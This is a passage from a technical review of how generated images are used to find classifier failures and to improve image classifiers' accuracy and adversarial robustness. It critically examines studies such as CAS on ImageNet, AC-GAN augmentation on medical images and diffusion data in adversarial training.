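The program then retrieved the 20 most similar real images for each generated one and kept those in which the detector found no leopard but the model still reported one. For each image it kept, it retrieved 50 more to check that the mistake recurred on similar images. For one model, PaliGemma, it found about 221,700 real images in 3,895 groups. In one group, PaliGemma mistook beads for a leopard. When the program started from the text prompts alone, it found only 99,300 images, so the optimised images helped to uncover weaknesses that the prompts missed.

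People checked ten images for each object. The object was present in 5.2% of them, 7.8% were ambiguous, and PaliGemma was clearly wrong about the other 87%. Because the images came from a search for failures, these figures don't give PaliGemma's overall error rate. The study used yes-or-no questions, so it supports the method more than any particular claim about digit classifiers.

It also provides a check on the test with other classifiers. The real images that fooled PaliGemma fooled eight other models only 10% to 49% of the time. Because the images were real, generator artefacts couldn't have caused these failures. A failure that doesn't transfer can therefore be a genuine fault of one classifier.

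Failing to find real examples is harder to interpret. Augustin and colleagues point out in *DiG-IN* that even a web-scale collection may contain too few images of a particular kind. Researchers can sometimes make the examples themselves. *DiG-IN* mentions an earlier study that used a 3D simulator to find weaknesses, then rebuilt the scenes by hand in the real world.

For digits, the researcher could easily do this by asking people to write 200 sevens with a hook and 200 without. If f misreads 30 of the hooked sevens and 2 of the plain ones, hooks are a real weakness, even if the generated images contained artefacts. If f reads all 200 hooked sevens correctly, its error rate on such digits is probably below 1.5%. The original failures would then more likely come from an artefact or another feature the researcher had overlooked.

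## Adding generated images to training data to raise accuracy

Adding GAN images to a classifier's training set has hardly improved its accuracy when real images are plentiful. On ImageNet, the largest gain was about 0.2 percentage points. Studies with a few hundred medical images report gains of 3 to 10 points, but these often come from comparisons that favoured the generated images.

### Can a generator add anything to its own training images?

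Suppose a hospital has 100 labelled X-rays and trains a GAN on them. The GAN's images depend only on those X-rays and on random numbers, so it seems they can't reveal anything about the disease that the X-rays don't. In symbols, let T be the true relationship between image and diagnosis, S the real training images and G the generated ones. Then

I(T; S, G) = I(T; S) + I(T; G | S) = I(T; S)

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The term I(T; G | S) is zero because, for someone who already has S, G adds only randomness.

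The equation is correct, but it applies equally to ordinary augmentation, which adds shifted, rotated or flipped copies of the training images. *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance* (Frid-Adar, Diamant and colleagues, 2018) reports that adding such copies to a small set of CT scans of liver lesions raised a classifier's accuracy from 57% to 78.6%. The copies contained no new lesions, but they helped because people used them to show the network that a rotated cyst is still a cyst, which it would otherwise have had to learn from real examples.

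A generator can also supply assumptions about how images vary. Suppose the slant of handwritten sevens follows a bell curve centred on upright, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. A researcher wants to estimate from 100 sevens what share of all sevens lean more than 20 degrees to the right. The true share is 2.3%. Counting them in the sample gives an estimate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Fitting a bell curve to all 100 slants and calculating the share from the curve reduces the standard error to 0.9 points, about the same as counting in a sample of 250. The gain comes entirely from assuming a bell curve. If the writers fall into two groups that slant in opposite directions, that assumption is false and the estimate will be wrong, and generating more sevens from the fitted curve will not correct it.

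Even a correct assumption doesn't remove the sample's errors. The average slant of 100 sevens typically differs from the true average by about 1 degree, and a generator fitted to them reproduces that error. *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (2020) demonstrates this with an idealised GAN, a bell curve fitted to 100 training events.

Other particle physicists have measured how much an actual GAN adds. Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020), in *GANplifying Event Samples*, found that GANs trained on simple invented distributions gave more statistical precision than their training samples. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) gives an example with 100 training points, in which a fitted function was as precise as about 500 real points and a GAN was as precise as a little under 300. The first 100 GAN points added as much precision as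 100 real ones, but the next 900 added only as much as another 100, and the benefit then levelled off. Watts and Crow (2024), in *An information theoretic limit to data amplification*, add that the larger sample can improve statistical significance but not the resolution of the measured variables.

*Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (2023) derives an upper bound on a classifier's error when GAN images are added to its training set. The bound depends partly on the total variation distance between real and generated data. The theory suggests that when the real training set is large, generated images are unlikely to improve accuracy noticeably and may reduce it. They can help noticeably when the training set is small and the classifier overfits, meaning it learns peculiarities of those few images. An upper bound can't prove that a particular classifier will get worse, but the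 experiments show a similar pattern.

### What a fair comparison requires

An experiment can show that a generator contributes useful assumptions only if it rules out simpler explanations for a gain in accuracy. The generator must train only on the classifier's own training images, since training it on others would bring in outside information. The comparison classifier, trained without generated images, should use the best ordinary augmentation available. Otherwise the experiment may credit the GAN for variety that flips and rotations would have supplied with almost no extra computation.

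Both classifiers also need the same amount of tuning. If a researcher tries six quantities of generated images and compares the best result with a single baseline run, the best of the six may beat the baseline by chance. The researcher should choose the quantity using validation images and keep the test images for the final comparison. The researcher should also control for training length and the balance between classes, because adding thousands of images can change both.

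The test images have to be real and, in medicine, should come from patients whose images were not used in training. If one X-ray of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the classifier may do well by recognising that patient's ribs. Images from a different hospital make a harder test because both the scanners and the patients are different.

If the classifier with generated images still wins, the generator has supplied something that ordinary augmentation and the classifier's own design did not.

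### Replacing ImageNet with GAN images

In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) tested several generators on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. To find each generator's classification accuracy score (CAS), they replaced every training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on these images and tested it on real photographs. Top-1 accuracy counts only the classifier's first choice, while top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five that the classifier scores highest.

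At 256 by 256 pixels, the classifier trained on real photographs had a top-1 accuracy of 73.09%. The one trained on images from BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN at the time, managed 42.65%. Top-5 accuracy fell from 91.47% to 65.92%. (In relative terms, top-1 accuracy fell by 41.6% and top-5 by 27.9%; the abstract has these two figures the wrong way round.)

Results varied widely between classes. With generated images, accuracy was slightly higher for six classes, including red fox and strawberry, but 0% for balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula. BigGAN-deep's overall scores did not show how badly it failed on these four, so breaking CAS down by class is a useful way to find what a generator can't generate.

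A classifier trained on images from VQ-VAE-2, which is related to the VAE, reached a top-1 accuracy of 54.83%, and no class fell to 0%. VQ-VAE-2's FID was 38.05, much worse than BigGAN-deep's 11.78. Ravuri and Vinyals also trained a classifier on VQ-VAE-2's reconstructions of the real training photographs, and its accuracy was 69.90%. Compressing and rebuilding the photographs therefore lowered accuracy by about 3 points, and using new samples instead of reconstructions lowered it by another 15. Most of VQ-VAE-2's shortfall evidently came from which images it generated, and relatively little from how well it rendered them.

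The results on CIFAR-10 were also poor. A classifier trained on BigGAN images scored 71.87% on real ones, compared with 92.58% for a classifier trained on real images. This is compatible with the success of BigGAN images as test data for the same task, because a test set can leave out some kinds of image without much effect on the total score, while a classifier may never learn to recognise a kind that is missing from its training set.

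### Why replacing and supplementing favour different images

BigGAN-deep draws its latent numbers from a bell curve. It can trade variety for quality by redrawing any number beyond a chosen limit, which is called truncation. A low limit gives clean, typical images that look much alike. The table shows how the limit affected the top-1 accuracy of classifiers trained only on the generated images.

| Truncation limit | Top-1 accuracy | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
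|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.11% | 339 | 20.75 |
| 0.50 | 15.66% | 316 | 14.37 |
| 1.00 | 39.07% | 215 | 7.42 |
| 1.50 | 42.65% | 109 | 11.78 |
| 2.00 | 40.98% | 50 | 28.67 |
| Real photographs | 73.09% | 332 | 2.47 |

At the lowest truncation limit, the generated images had a better Inception Score than real photographs but were almost useless as a training set. FID also predicted top-1 accuracy poorly, with a correlation of only 0.16 across the truncation limits.

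Ravuri and Vinyals then kept all the real photographs and added 25%, 50% or 100% more images from each generator. The low-variety images, which had been the worst replacement for real photographs, helped most when added to them, and some raised top-5 accuracy by roughly 0.2 points from 92.97%. Every other addition lowered accuracy, including the VQ-VAE-2 images that had been the best replacement.

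The reason is probably that a replacement set has to contain everything the classifier needs to learn. If it has no 1s with serifs, the classifier is never trained on one. In a supplemented set, the real digits already include them, so a generator that leaves them out does less harm. Bad images and wrong labels still mislead the classifier, but a low truncation limit makes both less common. By the same reasoning, an AC-GAN, which tends to leave out ambiguous images, should do less harm as a supplement than as a replacement. But the real data already cover clean, typical images best, which may be why the gain was so small.

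The 0.2-point gain may not be real. Ravuri and Vinyals trained classifiers with two batch sizes and described accuracies within 0.4 points of each other as a match. The gain appeared at several low truncation limits, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but those images all came from the same generator.

### What a good CAS leaves open

If the classifier trained properly, a low CAS is evidence that the generator has missed something. A high CAS is weaker evidence that the generator is good. Ravuri and Vinyals give three reasons for this.

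A generator could have a high classification accuracy score (CAS) even if half its images were worthless. If half were perfect digits and the other half television static, a classifier trained on them might still classify real digits accurately, because the static looks nothing like real digits and needn't affect how the classifier labels them.

CAS also measures only whether the classifier ranks the right class first. If poor training images lead the classifier to give a clear 7 a probability of 0.51 instead of 1, the answer still counts as correct. Scoring the probabilities would reveal this problem, although Ravuri and Vinyals found that doing so made little practical difference.

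Finally, a generator that memorised its training set would have the same CAS as the real data. Adding its images to the real data would be nearly useless, because they would only duplicate images the classifier already had.

### Diffusion models and the outside data they bring

Images from diffusion models have since come much closer to real photographs as training data. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Imagen, a text-to-image diffusion model, on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained only on the model's images had a top-1 accuracy of 64.96% with images of 256 by 256 pixels and 69.24% with images of 1,024 by 1,024, compared with 73.09% for one trained on real photographs. Azizi and colleagues shrank the larger images to 256 by 256 before training the classifier, and could not fully explain why these still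 gave higher accuracy.

With a simple training method, the accuracy gap between classifiers trained only on generated images and those trained on real ones was less than 4 points. Azizi and colleagues also trained 11 other combinations of network and image size with the methods the networks' designers recommend, and there the gap was 6.2 to 8.4 points.

Adding 1.2 million generated images to the real ones raised accuracy in all 12 cases, by 0.29 to 1.78 points. The table shows how a ResNet-50's accuracy changed as the number of added images increased, starting from 76.39% with the real photographs alone.

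| Generated images added | Change with 256-pixel images | Change with 1,024-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | +1.22 | +1.73 |
| 2.4 million | +0.77 | +1.09 |
| 3.6 million | +0.13 | +0.36 |
| 4.8 million | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| 10.8 million | −1.35 | −2.69 |

In Azizi and colleagues' results, the accuracy gain had nearly vanished with three times as many generated images as real ones, and it became a loss at four times. They nevertheless write that the boost remains significant at up to four or five times. They suspect that the generator's biases caused the decline. With images of 64 by 64 pixels, however, accuracy kept improving up to nine times the amount of real data, perhaps because such small images contain less to learn from.

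The same ImageNet validation photographs were used to choose Imagen's sampling settings and to measure the reported accuracy. This probably inflated the gains only slightly, because there were 50,000 photographs and a modest number of settings.

These results don't settle whether a generator can add anything beyond its own training images, because Imagen was trained on a huge collection of other pictures before it was trained on ImageNet. Information from those pictures could explain the whole gain. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compared generated images with real, task-relevant images retrieved from the generator's own training data. Training on the retrieved images worked better.

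This retrieval baseline is not always available, because the generator's training data may be private, proprietary or too large to download. In those cases, generated images may be the only practical way to use what the generator has learned. *The Unmet Promise* also suggests generating combinations of objects that the original collection lacks, since retrieval cannot supply them.

### AC-GANs with few training images

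Generated images are most likely to help when real images are scarce, and researchers have most often used AC-GANs in such cases. In *Investigating the Potential of Auxiliary-Classifier GANs for Image Classification*, Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues (2022) asked whether the auxiliary classifier could serve as the target classifier. The auxiliary classifier learns from both real and generated images, so its training includes a form of augmentation throughout.

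Three networks were trained on between 500 and 40,000 pictures from Fashion-MNIST and tested on 10,000 held-out pictures. They were an ordinary convolutional network (CNN), a standard AC-GAN with the same layers, and a modified AC-GAN. The modified version used a Wasserstein loss for telling real images from fake, with a penalty that stabilises training. It also used truncation when generating images to train the auxiliary classifier, but not when training the generator.

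| Real training images | Ordinary CNN | Standard AC-GAN | Modified AC-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 77.5% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| 2,500 | 83.5% | 81.2% | 86.0% |
| 10,000 | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| 20,000 | 87.5% | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| 40,000 | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.3% |

The standard AC-GAN was about as accurate as the CNN, except at 2,500 images, where it was less accurate. The modified AC-GAN outperformed the CNN by 1.0 to 2.5 points at every size, although many of the 95% confidence intervals overlap. At most sizes, truncation contributed more to the gain than the new loss did. Clean, typical images were the better addition to the training data, as they were with BigGAN-deep.

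The modified AC-GAN beat the CNN by 2.3 points with both 500 and 20,000 images, so its advantage doesn't seem to have depended on a shortage of data, although Dravid and colleagues emphasise the gains with little data. The CNN may also have been too weak a baseline. Its training images were randomly flipped both horizontally and vertically, yet Fashion-MNIST shows its shoes and shirts upright. The AC-GANs had no ordinary augmentation, so they avoided any harm from the upside-down copies.

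A test on new data is more encouraging. Networks trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images were also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 pictures that other researchers collected separately. The CNN classified 53.5% correctly, the standard AC-GAN 56.4% and the modified one 59.3%. The modified AC-GAN led the CNN by 5.8 points on this set, compared with only 2.4 on CIFAR-10. This may mean that generated images make a classifier less dependent on the details of one dataset, though 40,000 images is not a small training set.

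Dravid and colleagues also trained the networks on 800 chest X-rays, half of them from people with COVID-19. Accuracy was 94.0% for the CNN, 95.5% for the standard AC-GAN and 97.6% for the modified one. These figures come from a validation set of 1,000 images, not a separate test set, and they don't show how accurate the networks would be at another hospital.

### Liver lesions

Frid-Adar and colleagues compared an AC-GAN with another GAN on 182 lesions from one hospital in Israel: 53 cysts, 64 metastases and 65 hemangiomas, which are benign. They divided the lesions into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third, then rotated the groups. They kept all the lesions from each patient in the same group, so the classifier was tested on new patients from the same hospital.

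The baseline was reasonably strong, because rotated, flipped, shifted and rescaled copies were added until accuracy levelled off at 78.6%. The GANs were then trained on these augmented images. Adding AC-GAN images raised accuracy to 81.3%. Adding images from three separate DCGANs instead, one for each kind of lesion, raised it to 85.7%.

Adding AC-GAN images to the training data raised the number of lesions classified correctly by 5 out of 182, and adding DCGAN images raised it by 13. Even if the AC-GAN images corrected five answers and spoiled none, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 16. The DCGAN gain is harder to attribute to chance. However, Frid-Adar and colleagues tried six quantities of DCGAN images and reported the best result, and they don't describe using a separate validation set to choose the quantity, so their figure of 85.7% is probably somewhat too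 high.

They were surprised that the AC-GAN did worse and suggested that its discriminator had difficulty doing two jobs at once. The AC-GAN's bias against ambiguous images could also have contributed. Most of the baseline's errors were between metastases and hemangiomas, which can look alike, and a DCGAN trained on one kind of lesion has no class loss to penalize ambiguous images. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and training three generators instead of one could have helped for other reasons.

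The AC-GAN's auxiliary classifier, on its own, classified 79.1% of lesions correctly. Dravid and colleagues object that comparing it with the CNN was uneven, because Frid-Adar and colleagues designed their CNN for liver lesions but took the AC-GAN almost unchanged from Odena and colleagues.

### Mammograms from a different population

Jendele, Skopek and colleagues (2019) used a stricter test in *Adversarial Augmentation for Enhancing Classification of Mammography Images*. Their generator was a CycleGAN, not an AC-GAN. It changes the class of an existing image by adding signs of cancer to a healthy mammogram or removing them from a cancerous one. They trained the classifier on 2,193 images from Portuguese and American collections, tested it on 370 images from a different patient population, and repeated each experiment three times.

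Jendele and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier scores a random cancerous image higher than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 50%. Neither kind of augmentation raised the AUC, which was 83.5% without augmentation, 79.1% with ordinary augmentation and 82.0% with CycleGAN images. Comparing the CycleGAN images only with ordinary augmentation would have shown a gain of about 3 points. The researchers call the result inconclusive and suggest that noise in the data may be to blame, although they still write in the abstract that the method "helps enhance the performance" of the classifier.

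### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Waheed, Goyal and colleagues (2020) report the largest gain, in *CovidGAN*. They collected 1,124 chest X-rays from three public sources, 403 from people with COVID-19 and 721 normal ones, and kept 192 for testing. Adding 3,068 AC-GAN images to the training data raised accuracy from 85% to 95%, reducing errors from 28 to 10.

The baseline had no ordinary augmentation, so it is unclear how much of the gain flips and shifts would have achieved. The generated images also balanced the classes, taking the training set from 331 COVID-19 images and 601 normal ones to 2,000 of each. Of the 18 errors that disappeared, 15 were missed COVID-19 cases, which is the kind of improvement that balancing the classes would produce on its own. Waheed and colleagues could have tested this by repeating real COVID-19 images or giving them more weight. The larger training set also meant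 about four times as many weight updates, if both classifiers trained for the same 25 passes through their data.

The test images came from the same three sources as the training images. Waheed and colleagues removed duplicate images but don't describe splitting the images by patient, so different X-rays of one person could have ended up in both sets. They acknowledge that they didn't validate across hospitals.

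Many similar studies had the same weaknesses. *Leveraging GANs for data scarcity of COVID-19* (Ali, Grönlund and Shah, 2023) reviewed 43 studies that used GANs to make lung images. More than half trained on fewer than 1,000 images, and only three reported data from more than 500 people. Most used public collections, some of which shared images, so a test on a second collection could include training images from the first. Only three studies linked to their code, and one of those links was broken.

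Ali and colleagues also describe how a classifier can score well without learning about the disease. Some studies used a pneumonia collection of X-rays from children aged one to five, while most early COVID-19 images came from adults. A classifier trained on both may learn to tell adults from children. A GAN trained on the same images would reproduce this age difference. Adding its images to the training data could make the difference easier to learn, which would raise accuracy on test images from those collections.

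*GAN-Based Data Augmentation and Anonymization for Skin-Lesion Analysis* (2021) examined the same doubts more systematically, varying the type of GAN, the number of real images, the proportion of generated ones and the sampling method. GAN augmentation did not reliably improve the diagnosis of skin lesions, although it gave good results in selected cases. A team that tried only one of those favourable combinations could truthfully report a gain, but another team would have little reason to expect the same gain with a different GAN or dataset.

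## Adding generated images to training data to raise robustness

Generated images have improved robustness much more than ordinary accuracy. Among CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without outside data, the best accuracy under attacks that change pixels slightly rose from about 57% before 2021 to about 71% in 2023, largely because researchers added images from diffusion models to adversarial training. The results for AC-GAN images are less encouraging, because training on the failures that a latent search finds teaches a classifier to handle those failures but can also cause more errors on real images.

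Researchers use generated images in three ways to make classifiers more robust. They can search a trained generator's outputs for images the classifier gets wrong and train the classifier on those. They can train the generator to make hard images while the classifier learns from them. Or they can take ordinary generated samples, make small adversarial changes to their pixels, and use the results in standard adversarial training.

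In this work, "robust" can mean that a classifier resists small pixel changes, resists a new latent search, or does well on difficult real images. Improving one of these doesn't guarantee improving the others.

### Training on failures from a latent search

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, trained Song and colleagues' classifier designs on images from the AC-GAN search. The table shows accuracy before and after this training.

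| Dataset | Real test images, before | Real test images, after | Attack images, before | Attack images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 12.8% | 84.5% |
| SVHN | 97.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% | 86.4% |
| CelebA | 98.0% | 96.9% | 16.2% | 85.9% |

The retrained classifiers got most of the attack images right, but all three did worse on real images. On MNIST, the number of errors per 10,000 real digits rose from about 50 to 180.

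Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that the search degrades the images because it looks for ones on which the target and auxiliary classifiers disagree. If they kept Song and colleagues' settings, this can't explain the MNIST result, because those settings gave the auxiliary classifier no weight on MNIST. Wrong labels may be a better explanation. People rejected 11–15% of Song and colleagues' MNIST attack images, and training on the requested labels would teach a classifier to label some clear 7s as 1s. AC-GAN images may also lower accuracy even without a search. Training a classifier on random AC-GAN samples would have tested this.

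Their own method uses a StyleGAN, which has separate style variables for features such as colour and viewpoint, and noise variables for fine detail. Starting from a random image, it changes these variables in small steps that push the classifier towards the class it considers least likely. The image is kept for training only if the classifier fails within ten steps, because longer searches tend to produce unrealistic images.

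This method slightly raised accuracy on clean test images, from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN (photographs of ten kinds of scene), from 95.7% to 96.2% on CelebA-HQ faces, and from 96.1% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10. The labels were also much more accurate. The majority vote of three workers matched the intended class for 99.2% of the LSUN images. Short searches with a good generator seem to avoid the harm, but the two experiments used different generators, different searches and mostly different datasets, so it is hard to say which change mattered.

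Poursaeed and colleagues also tested the LSUN classifier on attacks it had not trained on. A classifier trained against PGD correctly classified 56.7% of images under PGD, but only 5.1% when the attack warped the image. The classifier trained on StyleGAN failures correctly classified 39.4% under PGD and 47.8% under the warping attack.

The StyleGAN method scored an average of 42.1% on four attacks it had not trained on. The best alternative, which trains on changes that a neural measure of similarity rates as small, averaged 36.5% on a different set of four. That set included the StyleGAN attack, on which the alternative scored only 18.3%. The fairer comparison uses the three attacks that neither method had trained on, where the StyleGAN method's lead is smaller, at 46.5% to 43.0%. Its accuracy on clean images, however, was 17 points higher.

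Stutz and colleagues searched near real training images instead of random generated ones. Their on-manifold adversarial training chooses the classifier's weights to minimise

Σ_n max_ζ L(f(dec(z_n + ζ)), y_n), with |ζ_i| ≤ η

where z_n is the latent vector for training image n, y_n is its label, and η limits the change. For each image, the program looks for the nearby version that gives f the most trouble, then trains f on it with the original label.

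On FONTS, with its exact generator, this considerably improved accuracy on new letters, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and smaller still on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs matched the data less well. On both datasets, Stutz and colleagues recovered the benefit without a generator by searching for the shifts, rotations and similar changes that most increased the classifier's error. This worked better than using random ones. A generator is therefore most useful for variation that a researcher can't easily describe in code.

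On-manifold training did not make the networks resistant to PGD. Resistance required adversarial training on images with PGD's pixel changes, and a network trained this way needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to be as accurate as one trained normally. Combining the two methods raised accuracy but reduced resistance to PGD somewhat.

*Universal Adversarial Training Using Auxiliary Conditional Generative Model-Based Adversarial Attack Generation* (2023) claims that training a classifier on AC-GAN images it misclassifies also protects it against pixel attacks. The method removes the penalty that keeps the latent vector near its starting point, adds a loss from ReACGAN, and uses mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels.

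The researchers tested the new method on AC-GAN attack images and five pixel attacks: PGD, FGSM (a single gradient step), BIM (several small steps), MIM (which adds momentum) and SPSA (which estimates the gradient instead of calculating it). Their baselines included a network trained against PGD and one trained on images from Song and colleagues' original search. The new method averaged 97.48% accuracy across the attacks on MNIST and 94.02% on CelebA.

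These results need independent confirmation. The PGD-trained network did slightly better than the new method against PGD, yet it reportedly lost up to half its accuracy against other attacks, including BIM. PGD and BIM both take repeated small gradient steps, so a network that resists one should usually resist the other at the same pixel limit. The tests may have used different limits or settings. Given Stutz and colleagues' results, it would also be surprising if generated images alone gave a network such strong protection against PGD. Mixup, rather than the AC-GAN, accounted for about 2 points of the average accuracy on each dataset.

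### Training a generator to make hard images

In a three-player GAN, the classifier competes with the generator throughout training. Vandenhende, De Brabandere and colleagues (2019), in *A Three-Player GAN*, gave the generator two goals, which were to make images that the discriminator accepts as real and to make images that the classifier gets wrong. The generator minimises

log(1 − D(x, y)) − λ L_C(x, y)

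where D is the discriminator's probability that the image is real, L_C is the classifier's loss and λ is a small weight.

The gradient that flows back from the classifier shows how to change each pixel to reduce the classifier's loss. To get the second term, the program multiplies this gradient by −λ before passing it to the generator, so the generator learns to increase that loss. The classifier's own updates use the ordinary gradient, so it learns to classify the same hard images correctly. In an AC-GAN, however, the generator helps to reduce the class loss.

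A small λ makes the generator favor realism over difficulty. Suppose it makes a picture of a stop sign, and darkening the picture lowers the classifier's probability for "stop" from 0.9 to 0.4. The classifier's loss rises by 0.81, which improves the generator's objective by 0.08 if λ is 0.1. If darkening also lowers D from 0.5 to 0.45, the realism term gets worse by 0.10, so the objective gets worse overall.

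Vandenhende and colleagues say that λ grows during training, but with their w of 0.1, the printed formula, 2w/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, raises it only from −0.9 to −0.8 as training progress p goes from 0 to 1. A negative λ would reward easy images. They almost certainly meant w to multiply the whole expression, as in w(2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1), which rises from zero to 0.1.

On two overlapping bell curves, the generator learned to place its points in the overlap, which an AC-GAN tends to leave empty. This confirms that the generator finds hard examples, but many of them have no single correct label. The generator can also raise the classifier's loss by drawing the wrong sign. The discriminator discourages this because it receives the requested label with the image, but nobody checked the labels by hand.

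The main test used simulated pictures of 14 kinds of traffic sign in clear, snowy, rainy and dark conditions. A classifier trained on the dataset's own images was right on 83.38% of test images. Accuracy was 83.23% when samples from an ordinary conditional GAN were added, and 85.41% with the three-player method. This suggests that the difficulty of the generated images mattered, since adding more of them was not enough to help. An AC-GAN's auxiliary classifier scored 79.23%, but it had a different network design.

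Vandenhende and colleagues call the resulting classifier more robust, but they tested only its accuracy on ordinary test images. Their experiment doesn't show whether the method protects against PGD or a latent search.

### Adding ordinary samples to adversarial training

PGD can turn an ordinary sample into a hard one by altering its pixels. In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh used this to address a weakness of adversarial training. They found that a network trained against PGD on CIFAR-10 resists attacks on its training images much better than attacks on test images. They hoped a generator could supply images to cover the space between the training images.

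Liu and Hsieh train an AC-GAN while using PGD to attack the real images that go to its discriminator side. During this stage, the auxiliary classifier is updated only on real images, as in Song and colleagues' AC-GAN. Liu and Hsieh then use this classifier as the target classifier and fine-tune it on real and generated images, both altered by PGD. The generator's training does not reward images that are hard to classify.

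The baseline was the same kind of network trained against PGD without a generator, and PGD was the only attack in the comparison. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the two networks had almost equal accuracy, 81.1% with the generator and 81.45% without. When PGD could change each pixel of these images by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, the generator raised accuracy from 23.58% to 30.25%.

The result was different on 143 ImageNet classes, where Rob-GAN raised accuracy from 20.05% to 32.4% on unaltered images and from 8.32% to 13.7% under the strongest attack tested. Both networks kept about 42% of their unaltered-image accuracy under that attack, so the improvement under attack came mainly from classifying unaltered images better.

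Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), kept the generator and classifier separate and compared several generators. They used only generators trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and took a million samples from each. An ordinary classifier f₀, with 95.68% test accuracy, labelled the samples. The robust classifier f then minimised

α E_real[max_δ L(f(x + δ), y)] + (1 − α) E_gen[max_δ L(f(x + δ), f₀(x))]

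where α sets the weight on real images, and δ is the worst change that PGD finds within 8/255 (about 0.03) per pixel. Using f₀ for the labels means that it doesn't matter whether a generator draws the class requested. But f learns any mistakes that f₀ makes on the generated images.

The table shows robust accuracy, the percentage of real test images the classifier still gets right after an attack. As a crude baseline, Gowal and colleagues also fitted a bell curve to the pixel values of each class and sampled extremely blurry pictures from it.

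| Source of added images | FID (lower is better) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Bell curve for each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE, a deep VAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% |

BigGAN helped only slightly more than the blurry pictures. Each figure is for the best of several mixtures of real and generated data, chosen using the test images, so some of the smaller gains may be due to selection. The baseline's standard deviation over ten runs was 0.39 points, far too small to explain the gains from StyleGAN2 and DDPM. A classifier trained only on the million DDPM images beat one trained only on the 50,000 real images.

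Gowal and colleagues argue that the added images must be varied and must complement the training set. They compared images using features from the Inception network. Images made by mixup stayed too close to the training images, while BigGAN's samples were mostly closer to each other than to real images. DDPM came nearest to an even mixture, although StyleGAN2 had a slightly better FID.

Adding DDPM images raised robust accuracy to 58.15% even when the ordinary classifier f₀, which labelled them, was only 74.47% accurate. Labelling errors may do little harm because the real images keep their correct labels and because adversarial training needs much more data than ordinary training.

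With a larger network and 100 million DDPM images, robust accuracy reached 66.10%, compared with 57.14% for the best earlier classifier trained without outside data. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 85.29% to 88.74%. Adding DDPM images also raised robust accuracy on SVHN from 56.83% to 60.90%. The gain on Tiny ImageNet was similar, but the generator used there had been trained on the full ImageNet, so outside data may explain some of it.

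### Better diffusion models and their limits

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) also found that diffusion models helped more than GANs, and it offers a way to predict which generator will help most. The method gives a real-or-fake detector increasingly perturbed images and measures how quickly its accuracy falls. If small perturbations make the detector fail, the generated images must be close to the real ones. This closeness helps because a classifier that is right on everything near a generated image will also be right on a real image nearby.

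Newer diffusion models raised robust accuracy further. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100 without outside data.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 74% with 300 million generated images. They also fitted a formula for the loss under attack, which simplifies to

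L = A/N^a + B(1 + FID)^c/D^b + E(1 + FID)^e

where N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The last term doesn't contain D, so poor images set a limit on performance that adding more of them can't overcome. FID works reasonably well here because all the generators were diffusion models or close relatives. It did not correctly rank StyleGAN2 and DDPM in Gowal and colleagues' tests.

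The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images, but this is a long extrapolation from networks that score 74% or less. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some attacks had changed what the picture seemed to show. One horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. So even a small limit on pixel changes doesn't always preserve the label on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, and some of a classifier's apparent failures are reasonable answers.

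Diffusion images remain a standard part of adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) says that adversarial training benefits greatly from large amounts of high-quality synthetic data. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call training with diffusion images the state of the art and add a second use for the diffusion model. When the classifier trains on an attacked image, they also train it to compute features similar to those the diffusion model computes from a noisy copy of the original image. This improved accuracy on clean and attacked images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

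### Testing on the generator that supplied the training images

The CIFAR-10 results above are fairly trustworthy because the attacks start from real test images and target each classifier separately. Tests that use generated images to fool a classifier are often less independent of its training data. In the 2023 AC-GAN study, a classifier trained on images from Song and colleagues' original search resisted that kind of attack better than one trained with the study's own method. The paper attributes this to the training and attack images being "in the same set".

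If f misclassifies an AC-GAN's 7s because of a faint grey grid, as in the earlier example, training it on 10,000 of these images can make it ignore the grid. Its accuracy on new AC-GAN images then rises sharply, but its accuracy on real digits may not improve, because they have no grid.

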